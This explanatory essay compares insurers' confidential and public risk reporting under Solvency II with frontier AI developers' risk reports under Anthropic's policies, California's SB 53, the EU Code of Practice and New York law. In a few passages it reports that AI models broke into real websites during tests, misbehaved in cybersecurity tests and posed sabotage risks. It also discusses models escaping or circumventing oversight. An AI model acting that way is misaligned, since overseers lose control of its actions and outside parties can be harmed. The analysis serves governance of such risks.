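# Confidential Supervisory Reports and Public Disclosure of Risk: Insurance and Frontier AI

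## How insurers and AI developers came to report on their own risks

In a risk self-assessment, a firm sets out what could go wrong in its business and how well prepared it is. European insurers must make one regularly. They send it in confidence to their supervisor, the public authority that oversees an insurer's solvency and can order it to act, and publish a separate report for everyone else. More recently, companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write assessments of those models' severe risks. They publish some of these documents, often with passages missing, and send others to public authorities. New laws in California and the European Union differ on what should be published and what should go to the authorities. Whether AI developers should copy the insurers depends on the purpose of the insurers' arrangement, which stems from an unusual feature of the insurance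 business.

### What an insurer promises

An insurer takes money now and promises to pay later, for example if a house burns down or for as long as a pensioner lives. It has to estimate what those promises will cost, and the estimate can be wrong for years before anyone notices. For example, an insurer might sell thousands of 65-year-olds a pension of €10,000 a year at a price that assumes they will live another 20 years on average. If they live 22, the insurer is short by about €20,000 per person, ignoring interest. For the first decade nothing looks wrong, because new premiums come in and pensions go out on time. Customers never see the faulty forecast and could not check it if they did. Insurers can also fail quickly, after a run of storms or a collapse in the value of their investments, but because they can also fail this slowly, a policyholder cannot judge an insurer by whether it is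 paying its bills today.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, makes protecting policyholders the main objective of supervision, ahead of financial stability. (Amendments take effect on 30 January 2027.) The legislators judged the older solvency rules inadequate and wanted each insurer's required capital to depend on the risks it actually runs. Somebody therefore has to describe those risks, and the insurer usually knows the most about them.

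Solvency II has three parts, or pillars, much like the Basel II rules for banks. FMA's *The three pillar approach*, a short account by Austria's financial supervisor, links each pillar to a different way of preventing insolvency:

- Pillar 1 works through capital. It contains the rules for valuing assets and liabilities and for calculating how much capital an insurer must hold.
- Pillar 2 works through governance. Insurers must have functions for risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial work, they must assess their own risks, and the supervisor reviews how they do all this.
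- Pillar 3 works through information. Insurers report to the supervisor and disclose to the public, in the hope of market discipline: pressure from customers, investors and counterparties who react to what they read.

Pillar 2 exists because capital cannot deal with every risk. The capital calculation covers operational risk, for example, but explicitly excludes the risks of strategic decisions and reputational damage. The formula therefore does not account for the risk that an insurer's board decides to buy a rival it does not understand.

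### Own funds, the two capital requirements and the solvency ratio

Own funds are the capital an insurer holds to absorb losses, mainly the excess of its assets over its liabilities. They also include certain debts, if the lenders have agreed to be repaid after policyholders, and, with the supervisor's approval, some guarantees that the insurer can call on.

The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the capital an insurer must hold to survive a one-in-200-year loss over one year. It is defined as the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's basic own funds at 99.5% confidence over that year. If L is the amount by which those funds fall over the next twelve months, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.995. An insurer that holds exactly its SCR therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than that within the year, provided the model is right. Among 200 such insurers, about one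 a year would do so on average, but these losses would cluster in certain years because a market crash hits all the insurers at once. Most of the work in calculating the SCR is estimating the distribution of L. Insurers do this either with a standard formula, which has the same design for every insurer, or with an internal model that the supervisor has approved.

The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is lower than the SCR and is calculated with a simpler formula, from data that auditors can check. An insurer whose capital falls below the MCR loses its licence if it cannot quickly make up the shortfall.

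The solvency ratio, own funds divided by SCR, is the usual summary of all this. Suppose an invented insurer has assets of €1,000 million and liabilities of €850 million, and all its capital is of the best quality. For simplicity, neither requirement changes as the insurer makes losses.

| | Own funds | SCR | MCR | Ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €150m | €100m | €35m | 150% | None |
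| After a loss of €70m | €80m | €100m | €35m | 80% | The supervisor expects a recovery plan |
| After a further loss of €50m | €30m | €100m | €35m | 30% | The licence is at stake |

Even in the last row, the insurer's assets exceed its liabilities by €30 million, so on paper it can still pay every policyholder. The gap between the two requirements gives the supervisor time to intervene, with increasing force, while the insurer still has money to protect.

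### The insurer's own view

The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) belongs to pillar 2. It requires an insurer to judge how much capital it needs overall, given its particular risks, risk appetite and business plans; whether it will continuously meet the legal requirements; and how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind its SCR. The last of these best shows why the ORSA is a judgement and not a formula, because the standard formula is designed to fit most insurers and may fit an unusual one badly. An insurer in that position is expected to say so in its ORSA. The insurer must also consider long-term risks as well as short-term ones, so the ORSA looks beyond the SCR's twelve months, and it must take the assessment into account in its strategic decisions.

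The European Union's legislators deliberately kept the ORSA separate from the capital calculation. An insurer need not build an internal model for it, and the result does not itself set a capital requirement, so a pessimistic ORSA does not automatically raise the amount of capital the insurer must hold. It may still lead the supervisor to examine the insurer more closely, and the supervisor can impose a capital add-on, which is extra required capital for an insurer whose risk or governance departs from what the standard rules assume. Solvency II treats the add-on as a last resort.

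The public gets less detail. *The Standard Formula*, a law firm's guide to the regime by Chaplin, Charalambous and Machado, says the published report covers how an insurer carries out its ORSA and how often it reviews the assessment. The insurer reports the findings to the supervisor. DNB, the Dutch central bank and insurance supervisor, also receives a narrative report with the same structure as the public one, plus material too detailed or confidential to publish.

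### What AI developers write

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for firms with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). But developers began writing about their own models' risks before these laws existed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first version of its voluntary safety policy in September 2023 and has since produced three kinds of document. Other developers use different names for their documents and divide the material differently.

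A safety framework is a policy that sets out in advance which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what protections it intends to have in place if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for the automation of research. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version is softer on this point, because it separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally promise to meet the industry-wide standard.

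A system card accompanies one model and gives the results of the tests the developer ran before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers tests of the model's abilities in weapons-related science and AI research, and concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. A system card gives readers more information about the model than about whether the company's overall level of risk is sensible.

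Risk reports try to answer that larger question. They describe what the models can do, how this could lead to catastrophe and what might prevent it, then state how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, and its reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted the August 2026 edition's revelation that the company had an internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released, and did not plan to release it. A system card would not have covered this model, because system cards appear when a model is released.

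The risk report came about partly because test results were no longer clear. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It therefore also published a written argument about the risk of sabotage, a format it had tried some months earlier in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Pillar 2 similarly calls for a reasoned account from insurers where a standard measurement is not enough.

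### No solvency ratio for AI

Unlike insurers, frontier AI developers have no single number that sums up their risk. Insurers write their ORSA alongside a capital calculation, and anyone who reads that an insurer's capital ratio has dropped from 150% to 80% knows roughly what has happened. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports as documents that quantify risk, but it has given its overall assessments in words. Bowman and colleagues put the risk from misaligned models (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) at "very low, but not fully negligible". In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk of this kind from very low to low because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

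There is arithmetic behind the words, of a sort. As thezvi describes it, the August 2026 report splits the danger from misalignment into several types and treats each as a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent

He accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. That seems right. Insurers estimate the chance of a bad year from long records of deaths, fires and market falls, and their models can still fail on rare, extreme events. There is no such record of AI catastrophes. AI developers mostly have other kinds of figures. The August report gave the unreleased model 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for the most capable released model. These scores are some evidence of ability, but they do not convert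 into a chance of disaster. A reserve of money also would not protect people from a mass-casualty weapon in the way that an insurer's own funds protect a pension.

This makes it harder to decide who should see the reasoning behind a risk report for AI than for insurance. An insurer can publish its ratio and keep the reasoning in its ORSA confidential, and the public still has a figure to assess. If an AI developer publishes its verdict without the reasoning, the public learns only that the developer considers the risk "low".

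### Who should read which part

The choice between confidential and public reporting can be made separately for each part of a document. A single AI risk report may contain an overall verdict, test scores, an account of a failed safeguard and a description of the security around the model. Someone trying to steal the model could use the security description but would get little from the overall verdict. The question is therefore whether a given part of a self-assessment should go to the regulator, the public, or a reviewer in between.

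Review by an outside body falls between confidential supervisory reporting and public disclosure. The reviewer sees unpublished material and reports its judgement. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included a version with five passages that the public could not read and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. One difference between METR and a supervisor is that METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

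Arguments about the choice often go wrong because people use "secret" for three different situations.

In the first case, the regulator has a document that is kept confidential from the public, as with the ORSA report. The supervisor's staff are bound by professional secrecy and may generally pass on what they learn only in a form that doesn't identify individual insurers, but they can read the report, question the insurer about it and act on it.

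In the second case, the firm withholds the document from the regulator too. An insurer that did this with its ORSA would break the law. Whether an AI developer would break the law by doing this depends on the document. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But under the procedures in Anthropic's policy for its own Risk Reports, unredacted copies go to at least 200 employees and, in some cases, near-complete copies go to outside reviewers. These procedures list no public authority as a recipient, though the company deals with its legal duties in separate documents. Readers of the published version therefore cannot tell from a redaction whether any regulator has read the passage. The US congressman Greg Casar made a related complaint after Anthropic's models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.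 The company had assured him that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour, and he replied that no one outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs.

In the third, there is no document. Managers may discuss a danger and keep no record, or decide not to look into it. A duty to assess the risk, which the ORSA rules impose on insurers, helps with this, as does a duty to show the methods used. A duty to publish does not help, nor does a regulator's right to inspect the files, and either might make the problem worse if managers respond by writing less down. Under a voluntary policy, the developer largely decides what to assess. thezvi thought it odd, for instance, that the August 2026 report did not treat cyberattacks as one of its core threats.

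Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company assessed a danger without writing the assessment down or never noticed the danger. According to the same commentator, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during a set of tests and broke into real websites on three occasions, and the company found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Even a candid risk report written before that review would have omitted those incidents.

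## Which insurance reports stay with the supervisor and which are published

An insurer under Solvency II describes its risks in four sets of documents. The ORSA report and the Regular Supervisory Report (RSR) go only to the supervisor. The Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) goes to both the supervisor and the public. Insurers submit the quantitative templates, which are standard forms for figures, to the supervisor and publish a selection of them with the SFCR.

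The rules for all four will change on 30 January 2027, when the amendments to Solvency II in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) take effect. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), which the Commission adopted before it had a number. A briefing by the law firm Debevoise, *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026), gives its publication date as 18 February 2026 and its final number as 2026/269. Ashurst, another law firm, expects it to apply from the same day as the directive.

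The table shows the new rules for an ordinary insurer. "DR" marks an article of the delegated regulation, and the other articles belong to Solvency II itself.

| Document | Articles | Reader | Content | How often | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA report | 45; DR 304 | Supervisor | Results of the insurer's own assessment of its risks and capital needs | Yearly, and after any significant change in its risks | Due with each assessment; Articles 35b and DR 304 set no number of weeks for it |
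| RSR | 35; DR 307–311 | Supervisor | Business, governance, valuation, risk and capital, including plans and projections | Every three years, or more often if the supervisor asks | 18 weeks after the financial year |
| Quantitative templates | 35; DR 304 | Supervisor; a selection also public | Detailed figures | Quarterly and yearly | 5 weeks after the quarter, 16 weeks after the year |
| SFCR, policyholder part | 51; DR 292 | Policyholders | Main results, capital and risks, in five pages at most | Yearly | 18 weeks after the financial year |
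| SFCR, market part | 51; DR 293–297a | Analysts and other professionals | Business, governance, valuation, risk and capital in detail | Yearly | 18 weeks after the financial year |

### What only the supervisor receives

Article 35 requires insurers to give supervisors the information they need to supervise. A supervisor can also ask to see, on a regular basis, other material that the insurer's board has prepared or commissioned. A supervisor that asks for this material can find concerns that appear in the board papers but not in the standard reports.

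Under Article 45 an insurer must carry out its ORSA every year, and again without delay if its risk profile changes significantly. The amended article also requires insurers to consider inflation, interest rates, their links with other financial firms, climate change, pandemics and other catastrophes, and whether they could pay what they owe on time under stress. If the supervisor makes a reasoned request, an insurer must also analyse how its own activities could endanger the wider financial system. This goes beyond the usual purpose of a self-assessment, since much of the harm would fall on other people.

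The RSR comes less often and covers more of the business. Much of it is material that a firm would not want its competitors or customers to read:

- projections of underwriting and investment results, and the assumptions behind them
- what the insurer's internal auditors found, and which problems remain open
- material failures of internal control, and compliance work that the insurer planned but did not do
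- how its capital might develop over the planning period, including under stress
- any foreseeable risk that it will fall below its capital requirements

An ordinary insurer will have to file a full RSR every three years. Small insurers can extend this to five years if the supervisor agrees, and some larger ones with simple businesses can also apply for relief. In years without a full report, insurers must still tell the supervisor about material changes and briefly explain their causes and effects. The three-year cycle already exists in some places. Milliman, a consultancy, describes Irish insurers that last filed a full RSR for 2022 and must file the next for 2025.

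The two confidential reports overlap, and the Commission has tried to avoid duplication. For instance, an insurer that has described its stress tests in the ORSA report need not repeat them in the RSR. Both reports go to the supervisor, so it doesn't matter much which one contains a given scenario.

Insurers report the figures in templates, in some cases item by item. In March EIOPA (2026), the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors, proposed cutting the number of quarterly templates for individual insurers by 26%, annual templates by 30% and data points by 22%. It believes these cuts would not endanger policyholders. The proposal follows a European Commission drive to cut reporting burdens by at least a quarter across all sectors, so the size of the cuts was not based only on which data supervisors use.

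### The public report in two parts

At present the SFCR is a single document. Chaplin and colleagues list its five chapters (business and performance, governance, risk profile, valuation and capital management) and a summary that policyholders should be able to understand. Insurers have 14 weeks after the end of the financial year to publish it. The new deadline is 18 weeks, because most insurers will also need an auditor to check the balance sheet.

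The new Article 51 divides the SFCR into a part for policyholders and a part for professionals because the two groups want different things. The legislators wanted the policyholder part to contain only what would matter to an average policyholder's decisions. Their example of information that would not matter concerns some insurers that may adjust the interest rates they use to value their promises, which can make their capital look larger. These insurers must publish the effect of removing the adjustment, but only in the part for professionals.

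The policyholder part must give the insurer's own funds, its solvency capital requirement (SCR) and minimum capital requirement (MCR), and the corresponding ratios for this year and last. It must describe the insurer's material risks and what it does to reduce them, and explain any breach of the capital requirements during the year. Every insurer must copy the Commission's paragraph explaining the SCR and MCR. A policyholder in another EU country can ask for this part in an official language of that country and must receive it within ten working days. The insurer may use machine translation if it discloses this.

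All this has to fit into five pages. The European Commission added that insurers may not omit or shorten the required information to meet the limit. A car insurer in one country may manage this easily, but a large group's subsidiary that has a dozen material risks will probably have to describe each in a sentence or two. Readers will then learn that a risk exists but little about how bad it could get.

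The market part is much longer. Insurers must break the SCR down by type of risk, explain how they value assets and liabilities, describe material concentrations of risk, and set out how an internal model differs from the standard formula. They must also describe how they determined their overall solvency needs, but they don't have to state the resulting amount.

Climate risk is a fairly clear example of the split. In its ORSA, which goes to the supervisor, an insurer with material exposure to climate change must analyse how at least two long-term scenarios would affect its business, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming significantly above it. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from this analysis. In its SFCR, which is published, the insurer must disclose whether its exposure is material and any action it has taken.

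The new article on governance disclosures also drops the requirement that the public SFCR describe the ORSA process, and the new RSR must include that description instead. Outsiders will have less information for judging whether an insurer's self-assessment is serious or a formality. The Commission presents the change as part of streamlining both reports.

Some insurers will publish less again:

- Small and non-complex insurers still publish the policyholder part every year. In two years out of three, their market part may contain only figures. They may also carry out the ORSA every two years instead of annually.
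- Captive insurers cover only the risks of the corporate group that owns them. They may skip the policyholder part and publish only figures in the market part, provided they sell no compulsory liability insurance. That condition makes sense, because accident victims outside the group would depend on such cover.
- Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, may skip the policyholder part. Their customers are professionals who can read the market part.

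These reliefs are generally smallest where outsiders depend most on the insurer's promise. Small insurers are a partial exception, because they receive reliefs even though a pensioner relies on a small insurer as much as on a large one. The supervisor can withdraw a small insurer's reliefs if it has serious concerns about the firm's risks.

Insurers with calendar financial years will publish their first SFCRs in the new form in 2028, by 5 May under the 18-week deadline. Shortly after the directive appeared, Lieve Lowet (2025) wrote in *Waiting for the European Single Access Point* that she expected the first new reports in 2028, and EIOPA has since confirmed this. Answering a question from the industry, EIOPA (2026) explained that the report on 2026, published in 2027, follows the old rules because it describes the insurer as of 31 December 2026, a month before the new rules apply. EIOPA's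 answer doesn't deal with other financial years, but on the same reasoning, an insurer whose year ends in March 2027 might have to use the new form that summer.

Supervisors will see the change earlier because quarterly figures follow the new rules from the first quarter of 2027. The guidelines that explain the requirements also change on 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and disclosure* (2026).

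Comparing insurers still takes outsiders some work. Each insurer normally publishes its SFCR on its own website and must keep it there for at least five years. Lowet, an EU affairs consultant and lobbyist, complains that readers have to go through the sites of more than 2,000 insurers one by one, except for those whose reports Ireland's central bank collects. A common EU access point will start collecting the reports only in January 2030.

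### Professional secrecy and stress tests

Article 64 imposes a duty of professional secrecy that stops supervisors from publishing what they learn about individual insurers. The duty does not bind the insurers themselves. According to Chaplin and colleagues, insurers may voluntarily disclose more about their solvency than the law requires, as long as it is consistent with what they tell the supervisor. An insurer could therefore publish the results of its ORSA, although Article 51 does not require it to.

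Authorities can still share confidential information with each other. In some countries a separate body monitors risks to the whole financial system, and insurance supervisors there must share with it any conclusions about those risks that they draw from insurers' ORSAs. The amended rules also let supervisors exchange information with tax authorities in their own country where national law allows it. If the information came from another EU country, the authority that supplied it must agree.

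The directive adds an exception for stress tests, in which insurers calculate how they would fare in a scenario the authorities choose. Supervisors may now publish the results, or send them to EIOPA to publish as part of an EU-wide test, but they don't have to. The new paragraph doesn't mention naming insurers, but supervisors could already publish anonymous totals, so the exception would add little unless it covered results for individual firms.

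Published stress tests are easier to compare than published ORSAs because every insurer answers the same question. But they reveal less about what each insurer itself thinks. If the authorities choose a fall in share prices and an insurer's managers are worried about something else, that worry will not appear in the published result.

The amending directive says little about why the ORSA should stay unpublished. Its two main recitals on the ORSA explain which risks insurers should assess and which authorities should share the findings, but they do not discuss publication. The European Union gave much fuller reasons for the design of the SFCR, where it had to decide what two groups of readers needed.

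### Two reinsurers in a storm year

The invented insurer from the previous section had own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €100 million, so its published ratio was 150%. Suppose it insures houses along a stormy coast and has bought cover from two reinsurers, A and B. In a severe storm year it would owe homeowners €160 million. It would bear the first €40 million itself, and A and B would each pay €60 million. Leaving out all other gains and losses, and holding the SCR constant, the outcome depends on who pays:

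| | Insurer's loss | Own funds left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both pay | €40m | €110m | 110% |
| One fails and pays nothing | €100m | €50m | 50% |
| Both fail and pay nothing | €160m | −€10m | Insolvent |

The managers think that a storm year this bad comes once in ten years and that each reinsurer would then have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both reinsurers would fail in 1% of severe storm years, or once in 1,000 years. But A and B have sold similar cover to other insurers on the same coast, so storms that hurt one would hurt the other. The managers guess that if one failed, the other would have a 60% chance of failing too. Both would then fail in 6% of severe storm years, or about once in 167 years.

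This guess matters because the SCR should cover losses up to the one-in-200-year level, which includes the double failure if it happens once in 167 years but not if it happens once in 1,000 years. If the calculation behind the insurer's SCR treats the two failures as nearly unrelated, the managers have good reason to think €100 million is too low. They decide the company should hold €160 million, enough to survive the double failure, but its own funds cover only 94% of that.

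Nearly all of this reasoning would go in the ORSA report. It would describe the storm scenario, explain why the managers doubt that the failures are independent and give their €160 million estimate. The new rules draw attention to this sort of risk by requiring insurers to consider both catastrophes and their own links with other financial firms. If both reinsurers suddenly looked weaker mid-year, and this significantly changed the insurer's risk profile, the insurer would have to repeat the assessment without waiting for the annual date.

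In its next RSR, the insurer would describe its current reliance on A and B, any further concentration it expected over the planning period, and how it intended to manage that concentration. If it was considering moving some of the cover to a third reinsurer, it would have to give the reasons and the likely effect. It would also have to report any foreseeable risk of breaching its capital requirements, unless it had already done so in the ORSA report. The templates would add figures, possibly for individual items.

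An analyst reading the market part would learn less. The insurer must describe its material risk concentrations, so it would probably disclose that it depends on a small number of reinsurers. It must also publish what it expects to recover from reinsurance and how much of its SCR comes from each type of risk. It must name the companies to which it outsources important functions, but the articles on risk do not require it to name its reinsurers. Under the amended rules, it could not get permission to omit its risk profile on grounds of confidentiality.

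It is less clear whether the analyst would see a sensitivity analysis. The directive expressly requires information on risk sensitivity only from insurers that matter for financial stability. The corresponding line in the delegated regulation has no such limit and requires the methods, assumptions and outcomes for material risks. Lowet, writing before the regulation existed, read the duty as applying only to insurers that matter for financial stability. Even if the duty is wider, the insurer might assume that both reinsurers pay when it publishes the effect of a severe storm.

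A policyholder would learn that the ratio is 150%, that storms are a material risk and that the insurer buys reinsurance to reduce it. These statements are true, but the policyholder would be reassured by the reinsurance, which the managers regard as the weak point.

None of the specific items in either public part requires the insurer to disclose the joint-failure scenario, the managers' doubts about their reinsurers or the €160 million estimate. The market part also requires any other material information about risk and capital. Information is material if leaving it out could influence the judgement of the report's readers, and an analyst who learned that the managers think the company is short of capital would surely view the 150% ratio differently. On a strict reading, then, the insurer might have to disclose its concern. But the insurer is the first to decide whether the information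 is material, and an outsider who has never seen the ORSA report cannot tell that anything is missing. The supervisor has both documents, so it can identify the omission.

The supervisor may also see a shared risk that the insurer cannot. Suppose five other insurers on the coast also rely on A and B. Each knows only its own contracts, but the supervisor can see from their reports that one storm could put all six in difficulty. The directive expects the supervisor to combine the results of the insurers it has asked to consider dangers to the whole financial system, and to tell them what to take into account next time. This works without publication, but it depends on the supervisor noticing the pattern.

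The supervisor could make the danger public by running a stress test that combines a severe storm with the failure of both reinsurers, and publishing each insurer's results. Analysts would then see that this insurer could run out of capital, but they would not learn that its managers had already estimated the chance at about one in 167 a year.

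## Which AI risk reports go to regulators and which are published

In the storm example, the supervisor could notice a missing concern because it had both the insurer's confidential report and the published one. Regulators of frontier AI will not always have two reports to compare. Under California's law, the state and the public learn about a released model's risks from the same document. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks and need not publish anything about the model.

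California's law is already in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed one in 2026. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice that sets out what they will report and to whom. Under all four, developers write the first assessment of their own models, as insurers do for their own risks under Solvency II.

### What California requires developers to publish

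The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers who expect their model to put many people out of work need not say so in any of the risk assessments the law covers.

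Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage these risks. It covers the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, the protections they apply, their use of outside testers and the security around unreleased models. They must review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

They must also publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which is all that smaller frontier developers have to provide. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A company that already writes a system card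 can include all this there instead of producing a separate document. The National Law Review lists both the framework and the transparency report among the duties already in effect.

A lot depends on the word "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Lending the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count, and neither does use by the company's own engineers, however extensive. Selling access to five selected customers would count, because the law sets no minimum number of users.

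Developers may redact the published documents on certain grounds and must keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send that text to the state.

### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal that accepts these summaries, as well as incident reports from developers and the public. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

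The Public Records Act usually lets Californians request documents that a state agency holds, but SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries, incident reports and reports from employees. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, highlighted the exemption for incident reports before the law took effect.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access. It justified this exemption by saying that the documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not argue that developers would write more frankly in private. The exemption covers a summary that explains how a model got past the company's monitoring, which would be obviously dangerous to publish. It also covers a summary that says only that the company carried out an assessment and considers the risk low, and the danger of publishing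 that is much harder to see.

The summaries also have fewer readers in government than the incident reports. SB 53 expressly lets the office or the Attorney General share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals for incidents each year, and the Attorney General must do so for employee reports. Neither has to report totals for the summaries, so a legislator who wanted to know how many developers had serious concerns about their internal models might not find out.

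A developer's published framework must describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Once the SFCR no longer has to describe the ORSA process, California will require more public disclosure about how companies assess risk than Solvency II does.

### How the internal assessments became confidential

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given redacted records to both the public and the Attorney General. The Attorney General could then have requested unredacted copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes that plan and the changes to the bill's successor.

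An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internally used models. By the September hearing, amendments had replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. The committee listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition, though the list does not link it to any particular opponent. Other changes on the list dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to revise their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before. The Governor signed the bill on 29 September.

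The committee still thought someone outside the company should receive the information. It pointed out that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models. This is a good argument for telling the state about internal models, but it doesn't show that only the state should get the information.

The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto had wanted developers' knowledge to reach outside experts as well as policymakers. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a reason for transparency about companies' internal risk assessments. Under the amended bill, outside experts have no right to see even a summary of the internal-use assessments.

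Some industry groups also objected to confidential reporting. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly floor, quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. The groups thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them from the state. That worry is reasonable, since an office holding every large developer's concerns about its strongest models would be an attractive target.

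However, the passage they quoted from the expert group supports their position less well. In it, the group accepts that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, and asks for care with specific details of concrete vulnerabilities. By that standard, developers could probably publish at least part of an internal-use summary.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU arrangement is closer to the one for insurers, because the regulator receives a full document and the public may receive a summary. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a safety and security chapter for developers whose models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models in particular could cause. Developers sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Signatories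 write a general framework, plus a Model Report for each model, and send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

A Model Report contains far more than the summaries that California requires. The developer must explain why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, give all the evaluation results relevant to those risks, and describe how it ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks, so that the office need not rely entirely on examples the developer picked. The report also covers the security protections, the limitations of the safety measures and, in general terms, the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

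Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the developer puts the model on the market. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to, so it cannot remove a passage to protect a trade secret. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Developers must generally update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months.

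Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including developers' trade secrets. The professional secrecy rule for insurance supervisors does much the same, and neither rule stops a company from publishing its own report.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the protections. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

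How much developers must publish under Measure 10.2 depends on the meaning of "necessary". One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary to assess the risk properly, because outside researchers often find mistakes in evaluations, or that the AI Office can assess the risk without the public's help because it has the full report. The wording seems to allow either reading, and the measure does not specify who chooses between them. In practice the developer will probably decide first, as an insurer does when it judges whether something is material enough for its SFCR. The AI Office can at least compare the summary with the full report, which California's office cannot do for released models.

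The Code gives regulators less information about models that stay inside the company. Under Measure 7.7, the first Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so internal use alone does not require one. The AI Office may learn about an internal model indirectly, because developers must estimate in their frameworks when they will reach their next tier of systemic risk, and must outline in reports on marketed models how more advanced models may differ. Neither document has to include test results for the internal model.

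### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, notes that the act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical, but they differ slightly. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, and California's text lacks those words.

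New York's frontier AI act did not originally require developers to send the regulator summaries of internal-use assessments. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act added this requirement to match California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives the regulator more control over the summaries than California's law does. Developers need the regulator's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months. The regulator may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. The summaries remain exempt from public-records requests after they are shared.

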